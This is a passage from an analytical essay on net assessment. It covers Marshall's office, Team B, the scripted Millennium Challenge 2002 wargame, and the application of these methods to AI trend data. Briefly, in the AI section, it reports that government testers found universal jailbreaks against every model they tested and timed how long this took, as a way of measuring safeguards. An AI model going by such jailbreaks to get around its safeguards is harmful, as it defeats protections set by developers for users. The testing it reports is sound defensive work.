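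Choosing the measures was difficult. A Department of Defense memo (1974) about a draft naval assessment agreed with the draft's message but called its comparisons "rather crude" and easy for a moderately knowledgeable critic to discredit.

Soviet military spending shows how much an assessment could depend on the choice of measure. Marshall cared about the burden, meaning military spending divided by the size of the economy. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the burden from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent because it had found that Soviet factories used far more resources than it had thought to make the weapons it already knew about. Marshall suspected that the CIA was also overestimating the size of the economy, which would make the burden higher still. Spending of 12 units is 12 per cent of an economy of 100 units, but 20 per cent of an economy of 60. These revisions made the Soviet Union's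 outlook over twenty years much worse, but they would not have changed a count of its tanks.

### Bombers and Soviet air defence

Marshall's best-known argument was about bombers. By the mid-1970s, a simple comparison of weapons made a new American bomber look like a poor buy. A missile could reach the Soviet Union in half an hour, while a bomber took many hours and had to get past more than 2,000 fighters and roughly 10,000 missile launchers. The United States had scrapped most of its own air defences because they could not stop missiles.

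Krepinevich and Barry Watts, another former member of the office, tell the story in their biography of Marshall, *The Last Warrior* (2015). Marshall asked why the Soviet Union had kept spending so heavily on air defence for three decades. One reason was that a German surprise attack in June 1941 had destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground. Another was that the country had the world's longest borders to watch. National air defence was also a separate service with its own commander and budget, so it would probably respond to a new American bomber by asking for more radars, fighters and missiles, and would probably get them. The Soviet Union could not spend the same money on missiles aimed at American cities or on tanks in Germany.

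By this reasoning, the United States could buy bombers partly to make the Soviet Union spend more on air defence, an option that counting weapons would not reveal. Suppose a bomber fleet costs $20 billion and leads the Soviet Union to add $30 billion of air defences. The Soviet Union would be worse off in a long competition, because it has spent more than the United States, and on weapons that cannot attack anyone. It would still look stronger in a table of weapons, because it has more launchers.

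It is uncertain whether the bombers had this effect. President Jimmy Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, Ronald Reagan revived it in 1981, and the Soviet Union kept buying air defences throughout. Carter had chosen to arm older bombers with cruise missiles, which the Soviets also had to defend against, so those four years are not a clean test of whether the B-1 drove the spending. But if the Soviet habit was as strong as Marshall believed, the spending might have continued without any new bomber. The argument also strained Marshall's rule against recommendations, because an analysis which finds that a weapon costs the enemy more than it costs the buyer is hard to read as neutral.

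### Why Watts thought surprise would persist

Learning a rival's habits makes some moves easier to foresee, but it doesn't eliminate surprise. The American victory over Iraq in 1991 encouraged talk of a "revolution in military affairs", in which sensors, computers and precise weapons would change how wars are fought. Marshall's office did much to spread the idea, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011) reprints a memo he wrote on it in 1994. A text from CSBA, a Washington think tank, describes an assessment of the subject as unusual for the office because it used little secret information and speculated about the future. The assessment suggested using wargames, field exercises and experimental units to find useful innovations.

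Some officers expected more from the new technology. One admiral thought it might let American commanders "see and understand everything on a battlefield". *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (Watts, 1996), written with Marshall's encouragement, argued against such hopes. *Friction* was the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's term for everything that makes real war differ from plans, including chance, danger, bad information and the resistance of one's own organisation. Watts treated a surprise attack as friction that occurs before the war begins.

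He started from Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor and asked whether better technology had since solved the problem. In October 1973 the United States had reconnaissance satellites, yet the Egyptian and Syrian attack surprised Washington as completely as it did Israel. Three days before the attack, the Pentagon's intelligence agency judged the build-ups on the two fronts to be a coincidence. In 1990 Kuwait's ruler saw secret American photographs of Iraqi troops massing on his border. The day before they invaded, he still believed that Saddam Hussein was bluffing and would accept money, as Iraq had in earlier crises.

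More photographs would not have helped, since the ruler already had the right ones and drew the wrong conclusion. A mistaken belief can distort both how intelligence services interpret evidence and what evidence they look for next. The attacker also may not have decided whether to attack. Israeli intelligence officers who later reviewed their own files concluded that Egypt and Syria had probably meant to attack in May 1973 and called it off at the last minute. A correct warning that May would have looked like a false alarm and made the next warning harder to believe.

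Watts then argued that surprise and friction have the same causes, so nobody can consistently hold that technology will remove one and leave the other. The argument is sound, but it shows only that the two problems are linked. His claim that either is unsolvable rests on history, which is a biased sample here because an attack that defenders foresee may never take place and then leaves little to study. Watts admitted that some unforeseen technology might conceivably end surprise. He also compared the task to finding the shortest route through many cities, a problem with no known fast, exact method. But computers routinely find routes that are very nearly the shortest, so the comparison is less pessimistic than he intended. His evidence supports the modest claim that surprise can become rarer and less damaging but is very unlikely to disappear.

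Another of his suggestions bears on measuring AI. He thought one way to compare the friction on two sides was to compare how many workable options each still had as a campaign went on, but he doubted that any single number could capture this.

### Team B

In 1976 the CIA let outsiders analyse its evidence on the Soviet Union and compared their conclusions with its own. Members of the president's intelligence advisory board thought the intelligence agencies' joint annual estimates of Soviet nuclear forces were too complacent, and proposed that a rival team study the same secret material. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, refused in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

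The agencies' analysts became Team A. The outsiders formed three panels, on low-altitude air defence, missile accuracy and Soviet strategic objectives. The panel on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, is now remembered as Team B. According to its own report, the organisers had picked members "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agencies did. When the two sides met that November, the CIA sent fairly junior analysts, who by most accounts were outmatched by a panel that included retired generals and Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary.

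Pipes's panel concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. In its view, the agencies had missed this because they counted weapons and assumed that Soviet leaders thought about deterrence as Americans did. Marshall had made similar complaints about counting. But the panel also treated a lack of evidence as a sign of danger. It found no proof that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, called the lack of proof hard to understand, and suggested that such a system might already be in service.

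After the CIA declassified the report in 1992, the arms control scholar Anne Hessing Cahn checked its forecasts. The panel had expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. In 1983 the CIA found that Soviet military spending had grown much more slowly since 1976 than the agency had believed. Team A also did poorly, as a 1989 CIA review found that the official estimates had for years exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. The organisers had recruited the panel to make the agencies' estimates of those forces more pessimistic, when they were already too pessimistic.

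The record on Soviet thinking is more mixed. Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers and officials for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), which Marshall's office commissioned. Soviet planners had prepared to fight a nuclear war, and to strike first if they were sure that one was coming, which supports part of Team B's case. But the leaders did not think they could win such a war in any useful sense. Team B had read the build-up as evidence of a plan for victory, but some of it came from the arms industry, which had enough political influence to deliver more weapons than the armed forces had asked for. Marshall's method was meant to detect this kind of institutional influence.

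Choosing a team for its views also makes its verdict nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the Soviet Union is seeking superiority, and knows that a panel of pessimists would answer yes 95 per cent of the time if this were true and 90 per cent of the time if it were false. When the panel answers yes, he should multiply his odds of 2 to 3 by 0.95/0.90, which raises the chance only to 41 per cent. If the panel had no fixed view, and would answer yes 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 30 per cent if it were false, a yes would raise the chance to 64 per cent.

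The pessimists may still offer facts and arguments that the agencies have overlooked, as Pipes's panel did. But an official has to judge those on their merits rather than count the panel as a second opinion. The Senate's intelligence committee complained in 1978 that the panel represented only one part of the range of expert opinion. Nobody had set up another panel of people who found the official estimates too alarming.

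### What happened to the Office of Net Assessment

On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment. In a memo obtained by Breaking Defense (2025), he reassigned its civilian staff, sent its officers back to their services and cancelled its contracts. The Pentagon promised a plan to rebuild the office in line with the department's priorities, according to a statement published by Small Wars Journal (2025).

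Saving money can hardly have been the main reason for closing the office. It cost $10 million to $20 million a year, out of a Pentagon budget of $850 billion, according to a New York Times report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). An article republished by CNAS (2025), another think tank, credits the office's dozen or so staff with foreseeing China's military challenge decades ahead. This praise comes from people close to the office, and outsiders can't count its failed forecasts because much of its work is secret. In *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment*, the military historian Lawrence (2025) says he heard that in its later years the office produced plenty of analysis but hardly any net assessments, though he admits this was partly rumour.

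The Washington Post reported on 24 October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it. The encyclopaedia article *Office of Net Assessment*, which cites that report, adds that its budget is smaller. But in August 2026 the Department of Defense (2026) issued a list of senior officials that still shows both the office and the post of director as disestablished. Both accounts can be correct if the restored office no longer has a director who reports straight to the defence secretary, as Marshall did. An office that writes unwelcome diagnoses needs a protector, and Marshall had one through the terms of a dozen defence secretaries.

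### Trend series for AI

Several organisations now keep data series on AI of the kind an assessment in Marshall's style would start from. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Different models take different tests, and old tests become too easy to tell new models apart, so raw scores are hard to compare over time. Epoch gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and chooses the values that best fit this equation to the known scores:

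predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch fixed the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. To find it, METR's staff record how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fit a similar curve. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) gives a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models, against about one hour in March 2025. That is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one roughly every 4.2 months. METR estimates that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. The comparison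 between the two horizons is rough because the newer figure comes from new and harder tasks.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 broke the trend on Epoch's index in 2026. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, it scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain would normally take around four months. Eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

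Both series describe only one side of a competition. They measure what models can do on tests, not how well anyone can defend against models or use them. A single index also hides the kind of difference Marshall looked for. If a model becomes much better at breaking into computers but no better at anything else, its average rises only a little, even though its users have gained a dangerous option. Watts saw the same problem in reducing a set of options to one number.

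The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, comes closer to a two-sided account in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). On the attacking side, it found that models completed half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. To test the developers' safeguards, the institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden request. They needed about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. They still succeeded every time, but tracking how long they take shows whether defenders are making attacks harder.

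The report has much less on institutions, such as how quickly companies fix the weaknesses testers find, or whether they keep a safety commitment when a rival releases a stronger model. Developers also choose when to release a model, so a trend in public models partly reflects commercial decisions.

Marshall could forecast Soviet behaviour because large organisations change slowly. An air defence service that had asked for more radars for thirty years would probably ask again. AI models lack this continuity, since companies replace them within months and a new model may behave differently from the last. His method therefore suits the companies, regulators and software maintainers around AI better than it suits the models, though the record on those groups covers only a few years.

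### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software first. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw in a program from exploiting it, or building an attack that uses it. Epoch found a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

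The next step in a net assessment would be to judge which side gains more. Defenders benefit most directly from finding flaws, since they can often repair one without building an attack. Attackers need an exploit, but they can let someone else find the flaw. When a software maker publishes a repair, attackers compare the old and new versions, work out what was wrong and attack users who have not yet installed the new one. A jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but not to find them, therefore seems to favour attackers, although a working exploit also helps defenders decide which of many reported flaws to repair first.

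How much attackers gain from a better AI model depends on how quickly their targets install patches. Suppose a hospital takes 60 days to install a patch and attackers need 10 days to build an exploit, so the hospital is exposed for 50 days. If a better model cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 59 days. If the hospital then starts installing patches in 20 days, the exposure falls to 19. In this hypothetical case, patching speed affects exposure more than the improvement in AI does, but a chart of model capabilities would not show patching speed.

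The assessment should also include Anthropic's own behaviour. The model was seven months ahead of the trend, which suggested that defenders had until about November before others caught up. Two months into that period, on 9 June, Anthropic announced a model of the same class for general use in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The defenders' head start then depended on how well those safeguards worked.

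Some of the missing data already exists. Since 2021 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has published a catalogue of software flaws that attackers have used, with deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. An analyst could compare its dates with the release dates of software fixes and new AI models to see whether attackers are getting faster and whether agencies are keeping up. The answer would be partial, because the catalogue includes only flaws that someone noticed being used in an attack.

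## Millennium Challenge 2002

In 1996 Watts doubted that technology would ever let commanders see everything on a battlefield. Millennium Challenge 2002, the most expensive wargame in the history of the US armed forces, ran from 24 July to 15 August and tested plans that depended on commanders seeing almost everything. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red and sank much of the American fleet in about ten minutes. The organisers restored the ships, and within days they were directing his forces themselves.

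Millennium Challenge 2002 has become the standard example of a rigged wargame. Van Riper's secret memo, which the Pentagon released in part in 2024, supports most of that charge. But the organisers had good reasons to restore the ships, the decision that popular accounts tend to blame, and much weaker grounds for what they claimed afterwards.

### The promise of free play

Joint Forces Command, a headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, ran the game. The command developed ways for the army, navy, air force and marines to fight together. In May 2001 it had held an earlier experiment, Unified Vision, in which Van Riper led a landlocked regional power. At a crucial moment the white cell told him that the United States had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried ballistic missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. Zenko (2015) interviewed most of the senior officials involved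 and reports in *Millennium Challenge* that the white cell assumed future American sensors would find the missiles.

Joint Forces Command then reported to Congress that Unified Vision had supported its ideas about future war. Van Riper objected that it had done nothing of the kind, and received a promise that "next year will be a free play and honest exercise". On 18 July 2002, six days before the new game began, the head of the command, General William "Buck" Kernan, repeated the promise in public. He told reporters that the game was free play and that "the OPFOR has the ability to win here". (OPFOR, short for opposing force, is the US military's usual name for Red.)

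### What the game was meant to test

Millennium Challenge cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people. Some fought a computer war from 17 sites, while others moved real troops and equipment at nine more. The computer war ran on 42 linked simulation programs. Army Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led a Blue team of about 350 people, and Van Riper led about 90. Gary Luck, a retired army general, led the white cell. *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, an official preview from DVIDS, said the Pentagon and Congress would use the data to judge progress in transforming the armed forces.

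The experiment had a written hypothesis, which Myers (2002), in *Millennium Challenge 2002*, sets out. Myers was an analyst at Joint Forces Command. The hypothesis was that Blue could carry out "rapid decisive operations", which roughly means winning quickly at low cost, if it had three new things:

- A standing headquarters, with 50 to 60 people from all the services who already work together and know the region, so that a commander does not have to assemble a staff in a crisis.
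- An operational net assessment, which combines intelligence from many agencies and links each possible action to its likely effects on the enemy's politics, economy and armed forces.
- Effects-based operations, which use diplomacy, information, money and force together to change what enemy leaders are willing and able to do, instead of wearing down their army.

Under the hypothesis, Blue would succeed against "a determined 2007 enemy". Testing that claim requires an enemy who is free to fight with determination. The command was also testing a fourth main concept, a group of civilian officials who would connect the military headquarters with the rest of the government.

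The schedule made it hard to let the Red commander act freely. Congress had ordered an experiment with live as well as simulated forces, so paratroopers and marines had to make real landings in the United States while the simulated war went on. The war in Afghanistan needed the same aircraft and ships, and Kernan had the C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours. The landings therefore had to go ahead on time whatever had happened in the simulated Gulf. Kernan had in effect promised both the landings and a Red commander who could win, but a Red win might make the landings impossible.

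### Red strikes first

The scenario was set in 2007 in a Gulf country that resembled both Iran and Iraq and was recovering from an earthquake. Van Riper played a major general who controlled the south of the country and had occupied some disputed islands. A retired ambassador, Robert Oakley, played the country's civilian leader. Van Riper hid his plans from Oakley, and learned after the game that Oakley had hidden his own aims too. So even Red contained the separate centres of decision that Schelling wanted in a game.

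Van Riper described his reasoning in a memo dated 12 August 2002, available from the National Security Archive as *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). On the afternoon before the game began, Blue delivered a diplomatic note that threatened to use "all necessary means". Blue then issued a declaration with eight demands for him to meet by 10 a.m. on 27 July, Washington time. The last demand was surrender, according to Zenko. Van Riper expected Blue to attack at the deadline.

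Van Riper had other reasons to think war was coming. The real US government had been announcing since June that it would attack threats before they materialised. Blue's doctrine of rapid decisive operations was also most dangerous to a country that let Blue attack first. He had twice tried and failed to open talks. On 26 July he rehearsed his strike with about two-thirds of the aircraft, keeping them over land, and Blue did not react. Early the next morning a second group of American amphibious ships, which carry troops for landings, came through the strait. He wrote that he "saw no option except to strike Blue first". The dates in the memo suggest that he did so the same day.

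Blue could intercept phone calls and radio messages, so Red sent its most sensitive orders by courier. Its control towers cleared aircraft for takeoff with flashing lights instead of radio. Red then attacked the fleet with missiles fired from shore, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, and with speedboats loaded with explosives.

Red's missiles had to arrive together to overwhelm the fleet's defences. Suppose the defences can shoot down ten missiles a minute and Red has 40. The defences stop all of them if they arrive evenly over four minutes, but 30 get through if they all arrive within one minute. In the exercise, Aegis, the system American warships use to track and intercept missiles, could not cope with the number that came at once. Van Riper told Zenko that the attack was over in "five, maybe ten minutes".

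The speedboats became the most famous part of the attack. U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002), an early analysis based on leaks, attributes the whole disaster to small boats. In this version, the boats sailed around until the Americans took their movements for routine, then attacked on a code word in the call to prayer on state radio. But Van Riper's memo lists the small boats among unusual weapons that "had minimal effects". When a reporter suggested in September that cruise missiles had caused most of the losses, Kernan agreed this was possible. Red's primitive methods seem to have mattered mainly for hiding the orders, and fairly modern missiles sank the ships.

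Blue had an accurate warning of the attack about twelve days before it happened. An intelligence assessment dated 15 July, which Van Riper quoted in the memo, reported that Red's aircraft were training over water and judged that they were practising to hit an important American ship with missiles from the surface and the air at almost the same moment.

Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's experiments, discussed the failure at a press conference published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He and the other controllers could see both sides and watched the strike coming. Bell sensed that something was wrong, but his staff had no idea. Like the Americans at Pearl Harbor, Blue had the signal but did not recognise it. The operational net assessment, one of the ideas under test, was supposed to combine such clues, so the lapse was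 also evidence about that idea. Cash admitted, "Well, obviously, it failed." He blamed the technology used to combine the agencies' intelligence, and expected the idea to have extraordinary value in five years.

### How many ships Red sank

Most accounts say that Red sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Others put the total at 16. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* adds that the attack would have caused 20,000 casualties.

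The memo contains a more careful count by a retired naval officer who had 30 years' experience in surface ships and had commanded a unit that trains sailors in firefighting and damage control. He went through the hits ship by ship, classing some ships as destroyed and others as out of action, which may be one reason the published totals differ. His list of losses included several major warships and four amphibious ships. The white cell ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and declared many of the ships on his list fully operational.

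The officer later learned that a fault in the simulation had kept Blue's defensive missiles from stopping missiles launched from aircraft. He removed every hit by an air-launched missile and counted again, which took only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, off the list. That fault had therefore hardly affected the result, although the simulation had other faults that he did not correct.

Van Riper wrote that the white cell had worked out its own figure for the damage Red could have done, based on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". Luck had telephoned Kernan with news of the strike, and Kernan told the white cell to refloat the ships. "I had to do the forcible entry piece," Kernan told Zenko, meaning the landings.

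### Moves the white cell barred

Restoring the fleet attracted most of the attention, but the white cell had begun to restrict Red before the game started. The memo records these requests and the reasons for refusing them:

| What Red wanted to do | What the white cell decided | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Lay mines and fire on US ships from merchant vessels in the weeks before play | Barred | Blue could not revise its orders before the start |
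| Conceal whether the southern general obeyed the government | Restrained for the first two days | Officials playing Blue's civilian agencies had other work |
| Have terrorists shoot down a civilian airliner that was carrying US forces, 27 July | Barred | Blue's deployment schedule was running on a computer with little spare memory |
| Use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland, 29 July | Barred | It did not match the general's character |

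Most of these reasons are practical and believable, but together they protected Blue's arrival in the Gulf, when a fleet coming from far away is most exposed. Blue's carrier and landing ships began the game inside the Gulf because Red had been unable to interfere with their journey.

The ban on nerve gas is harder to assess because officials kept changing the reason. Van Riper objected that the character Joint Forces Command had given him was clearly willing to use chemical weapons against an invasion. When Red asked again on 1 August, the white cell answered that the game was classified only as secret and that Blue's response would involve more sensitive information. Kernan gave the most convincing explanation in September. He said that in a real war Blue would have waited for the gas to clear or landed elsewhere, but in the exercise he had 36 hours and few other training areas.

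According to Zenko, Kernan had also objected to the strike on the fleet, telling Van Riper, "You are playing out of character", and insisting that the enemy would never have done it. If a white cell strictly requires Red to stay in character, Red can make only the moves that the white cell already expects and can no longer surprise anyone.

Joint Forces Command did not have enough staff to run the war game around the clock, so it declared the hours from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. "non-experimental" and told Red not to start any significant attack during them. On 28 July it also banned Red from moving its ships overnight, on the grounds that Blue's would not be moving either. The next day it let both sides move overnight, but on land "Red forces will not initiate combat but Blue may". Nate Jones's account of the memo in the Washington Post, *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*,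 gives the impression that the rule on land combat applied all the time, but it applied only at night. Van Riper thought that losing the nights was a significant restriction and that the confusion over the rule changes was a minor one.

Red also faced weapons that did not exist. The white cell limited Red to equipment that such a country could reasonably own by 2007, while Blue had an airborne laser and other systems that the Pentagon did not expect to field until well after then. During the game Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors than the navy would have owned, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusion from Blue's success at missile defence.

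### Effects that the scoring left out

In some cases the white cell allowed a Red move and then gave it no effect. Terrorists working with Red carried out nine successful attacks on targets in Blue's area of operations. The simulation did not represent the damage properly, so Blue's operations never slowed. The only response Red saw was a raid against a single person.

Red's couriers caused a similar problem. White cell staff used a computer model to work out how Blue's bombing affected Red's communications. They assumed that once Blue had destroyed certain links, Red's commanders would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could tap. Red had planned for this and discouraged using phones for anything but routine messages. By Van Riper's account, the white cell kept its assumption until his staff had explained their methods in detail, even though the information was already in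 Blue's database.

The scoring could also hide Blue's mistakes. On 5 August Blue bombed Red's last store of chemical weapons, and the white cell ruled that the bombs had destroyed the whole store and hurt nobody. At the September press conference, Kernan and Cash said that what appears to be the same strike would have spread the chemicals, with horrific effects on civilians. Cash thought the controllers should never have allowed it.

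### Red loses its commander

On 29 July, probably two days after the strike, the exercise director began sending orders for Red's forces straight to Van Riper's chief of staff. The director did this because Blue had "not set conditions" for the landings, meaning that too many of Red's defences had survived, and Red's simulated forces needed to match what the live troops were about to do.

Van Riper copied some of the resulting messages into his memo. One lists Red's surviving anti-aircraft launchers and those that should turn on their radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. If that failed, the controllers would switch the launchers off in a "surgical process". According to a later message, a launcher site near the paratroopers' route was still active and would probably have to be turned off too. Zenko writes that the white cell also forbade Red to fire at the V-22 Ospreys and C-130s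 carrying Blue's troops. Van Riper told his staff to obey the chief of staff, gave up command six days into the game and stayed on as an adviser.

The controllers then scripted much of the remaining war. On 5 August Blue could not gather enough troops to attack all four disputed islands, so the controllers had Red's forces on two of them surrender. Blue also wanted to capture or kill the southern general. Red had placed him in the simulation, but Blue's sensors could not find him, so the controllers gave Blue his location every day from 5 August until his planned death on 9 August.

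Another scripted operation was more relevant to the hypothesis. Early in the game, Blue planned a small special forces raid against a terrorist group and a fishing company that worked with it. At a review on 1 August, Bell cited the plan as proof that the operational net assessment was useful. But the information behind the plan had come from special forces experts in the white cell. According to Van Riper, staff later "reversed-engineered" the operation to make it appear to come from the assessment's database. If he was right, the organisers had produced the evidence for the idea they were testing.

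Van Riper rated most of the restrictions by how much they would distort the results, and called several minor. He accepted that Red might have been too strong on the islands from the start, or that the simulation might have left it with more troops there than it should have had. He concluded that the result had been "preordained from at least 31 July".

### The memo and the official report

On 12 August, three days before the game ended, Van Riper also e-mailed some colleagues. He feared that Joint Forces Command would again use his name to endorse a concept that had failed, as he believed it had after Unified Vision. The *Army Times* soon obtained the e-mail. Slate later quoted his main fear, that commanders would go to war using ideas that had "never been properly grounded in any sort of an experiment".

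Van Riper gave six copies of the longer memo to the command's leaders and, according to Zenko, never received a reply. Kernan said in September that he had read it and that his staff were assessing it with the other data. The memo was classified. Nate Jones requested its release in 2013, and the request took eleven years and passed through five agencies, according to the National Security Archive (2024). Van Riper said that "some of the things that we learned were never shared."

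U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millenium Challenge 2002 Final Report* runs to 752 pages and became public about ten years after the game. Its opening calls the game the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". A later passage, which Zenko quotes, says that Red's free play was "eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted" and adds, "This scripting ensured a blue team operational victory." The report also says that the changing rules may have given Blue an advantage. According to Nate Jones, it described the loss of the carrier group as "moderately unsuccessful".

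Critics often add that the game predicted the trouble American forces had in Iraq the following year. Slate argued this in March 2003, after the US Army's commander in the field said that the enemy was "a bit different than the one we war-gamed against". Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had also asked Kernan which lessons from the game might apply to Iraq.

The exercise only loosely resembled the Iraq war, because Red's great success was a missile strike on a fleet and Iraq's militias fought on land. The wider lesson still applied, that a weaker enemy could avoid the kind of war Blue was built for and hide its orders from American surveillance. Anyone planning the invasion could have used that lesson, but it is hard to say whether an unscripted game would have changed the plan.

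### The case for Joint Forces Command

Much of the official defence is reasonable. According to Nextgov (2002), General Peter Pace, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, distinguished an experiment such as Millennium Challenge, which its organisers may adjust to see what happens, from an exercise, which leaves more room for free play. Pace defended the restart well in a remark quoted in *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective*: if Red killed him on the first day, he could sit idle for the next 13 days, or the organisers could revive him and get 13 more days of experiment out of him. Naval Gazing (2018) similarly argues that because the purpose is not to find out who wins, it makes sense to learn from a surprise that would end the event early, then reset and continue.

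About a fifth of the participants were in live training. Their units had given up other work to be there, some while preparing for a real war. Soldiers at Fort Bragg and marines off San Diego were waiting for orders. Sending them home because some ships had sunk in a computer simulation would have wasted their time and most of the money.

Kernan also argued that the strike had been too easy. The navy complained to him, "We never fight this way." The real landing ships had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast, away from commercial shipping. The simulation copied their positions, which put Blue's fleet within sight of the enemy shore when it would normally have stayed over the horizon. The ships' automatic defences then began shooting at simulated airliners and merchant ships, so the controllers switched some of the defences off.

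Those are serious flaws, and the naval expert's recount did not correct for either. Fewer ships might well have sunk in a fairer simulation. But the Gulf is narrow, so a fleet inside it cannot get very far from land, and crowded shipping lanes are a real problem for automatic defences. The flaws also don't explain why Blue's staff missed the preparations. When a reporter pressed Cash on whether the navy wanted to be able to fight in crowded coastal waters, he rejected the comparison but also asked why the staff hadn't expected any of this.

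Van Riper was not a neutral witness, because he already thought the new concepts were dangerous and, Zenko writes, set out to win outright and show their weaknesses. Kernan knew this and says he picked Van Riper because he was controversial. Choosing him is easier to defend than the choice of Team B in 1976, because a Red commander makes moves instead of giving opinions, and his scepticism doesn't affect whether his missiles hit. His opinions matter more in the memo, where he judged the concepts themselves, though the official report agrees with him on the most important point.

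Kernan also complained that Van Riper cared only about Red and did not want to know about the timetable. A commander who knows when the real aircraft must fly can exploit that knowledge, so there was a case for not telling Van Riper. But he had been told he would have free play, and he then discovered each limit only when he ran into it. Kernan later said of the phrase "free play", "I used it, and I wished I hadn't."

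Bell took the defeat better than his superiors. He said that Red had "sunk my damn navy" and that everyone had learned a great lesson. After the restart, his team applied what it had learned and repelled further attacks. Bell estimates that he set up at least 20 red teams in later commands, and the armed forces eventually wrote doctrine for such teams. This is his own account, given years later. Still, it suggests that the surprise changed how at least one senior officer worked, even though the official result left it out.

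### The restart and the claim of validation

Restoring the fleet was the right decision. The opening strike had already produced a result, and continuing the exercise did not invalidate it. The organisers could have reported that Blue's new methods had failed to detect a large attack in free play, warned about the simulation's faults, and described the remaining weeks as a rehearsal against a scripted enemy.

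After the e-mail leaked, officials instead insisted that the game had validated all 11 of its major concepts, according to Zenko. That claim was indefensible for the central hypothesis. From 29 July Blue was going to win whether or not its methods worked, so its victory was not evidence that they did. A retired colonel who liked the concepts told the *Army Times* that he objected only to the suggestion that the game had validated them and that it was "time to pay for them".

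By mid-September Kernan had scaled back his claims, saying that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward: the standing headquarters and the group of civilian officials. He said effects-based operations needed more work and the tools for the operational net assessment did not exist yet. His assessment was more honest than Zenko's summary of the official response suggests, and it roughly matched what the opening strike had shown.

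The standing headquarters was a fair choice because some of its benefits do not depend on what the enemy does. When the corps due to lead Blue left for Afghanistan in June, the permanent staff helped Bell's headquarters take over with less than two weeks' notice. Bell also directed the landings from an aircraft while in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders. A scripted war can show that the equipment works and that people can plan quickly with it.

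There was less evidence for the civilian group. The white cell had restrained Red's most difficult political strategy because Blue had too few civilian officials to deal with it, and Van Riper saw almost no diplomacy from Blue. The larger claim persisted in the winter of 2002–03, when Myers wrote that most participants thought the game had succeeded in determining whether American forces could conduct rapid decisive operations in that decade. He accepted that they could not yet do so on the scale desired, but predicted that they would be able to if the command's recommendations were carried out. Play in the weeks after 29 July could not support that prediction.

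Kernan told reporters that he would rather test such concepts in simulation, where his staff can stop, change a setting and run the same event again. They could have rerun the opening strike this way, once with the ships farther from shore and once with their defences switched on. Whether the fleet survived or sank again, the navy would have learned more than it did from two and a half weeks of scripted play.

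## Rules for red teams after 2002, and whether they work

A year after Millennium Challenge, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, examined why the Pentagon's red teams so rarely changed anything. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (Defense Science Board, 2003) called their record "mixed at best" and judged the 2002 exercise more a demonstration than an experiment. Armed forces and game designers have since written a lot of guidance on how to do better. Most of the rules respond to remembered failures, and few came from experiments.

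### Independence, access and a protector

The board used "red team" broadly enough to include panels of independent advisers. Such a team can fail because it never gets a clear objective or because it starts guessing what its sponsor would like to hear. It can also keep its independence but be so far removed from decisions that managers treat it as just another critic. If it leaks its findings, the people it advises stop trusting it.

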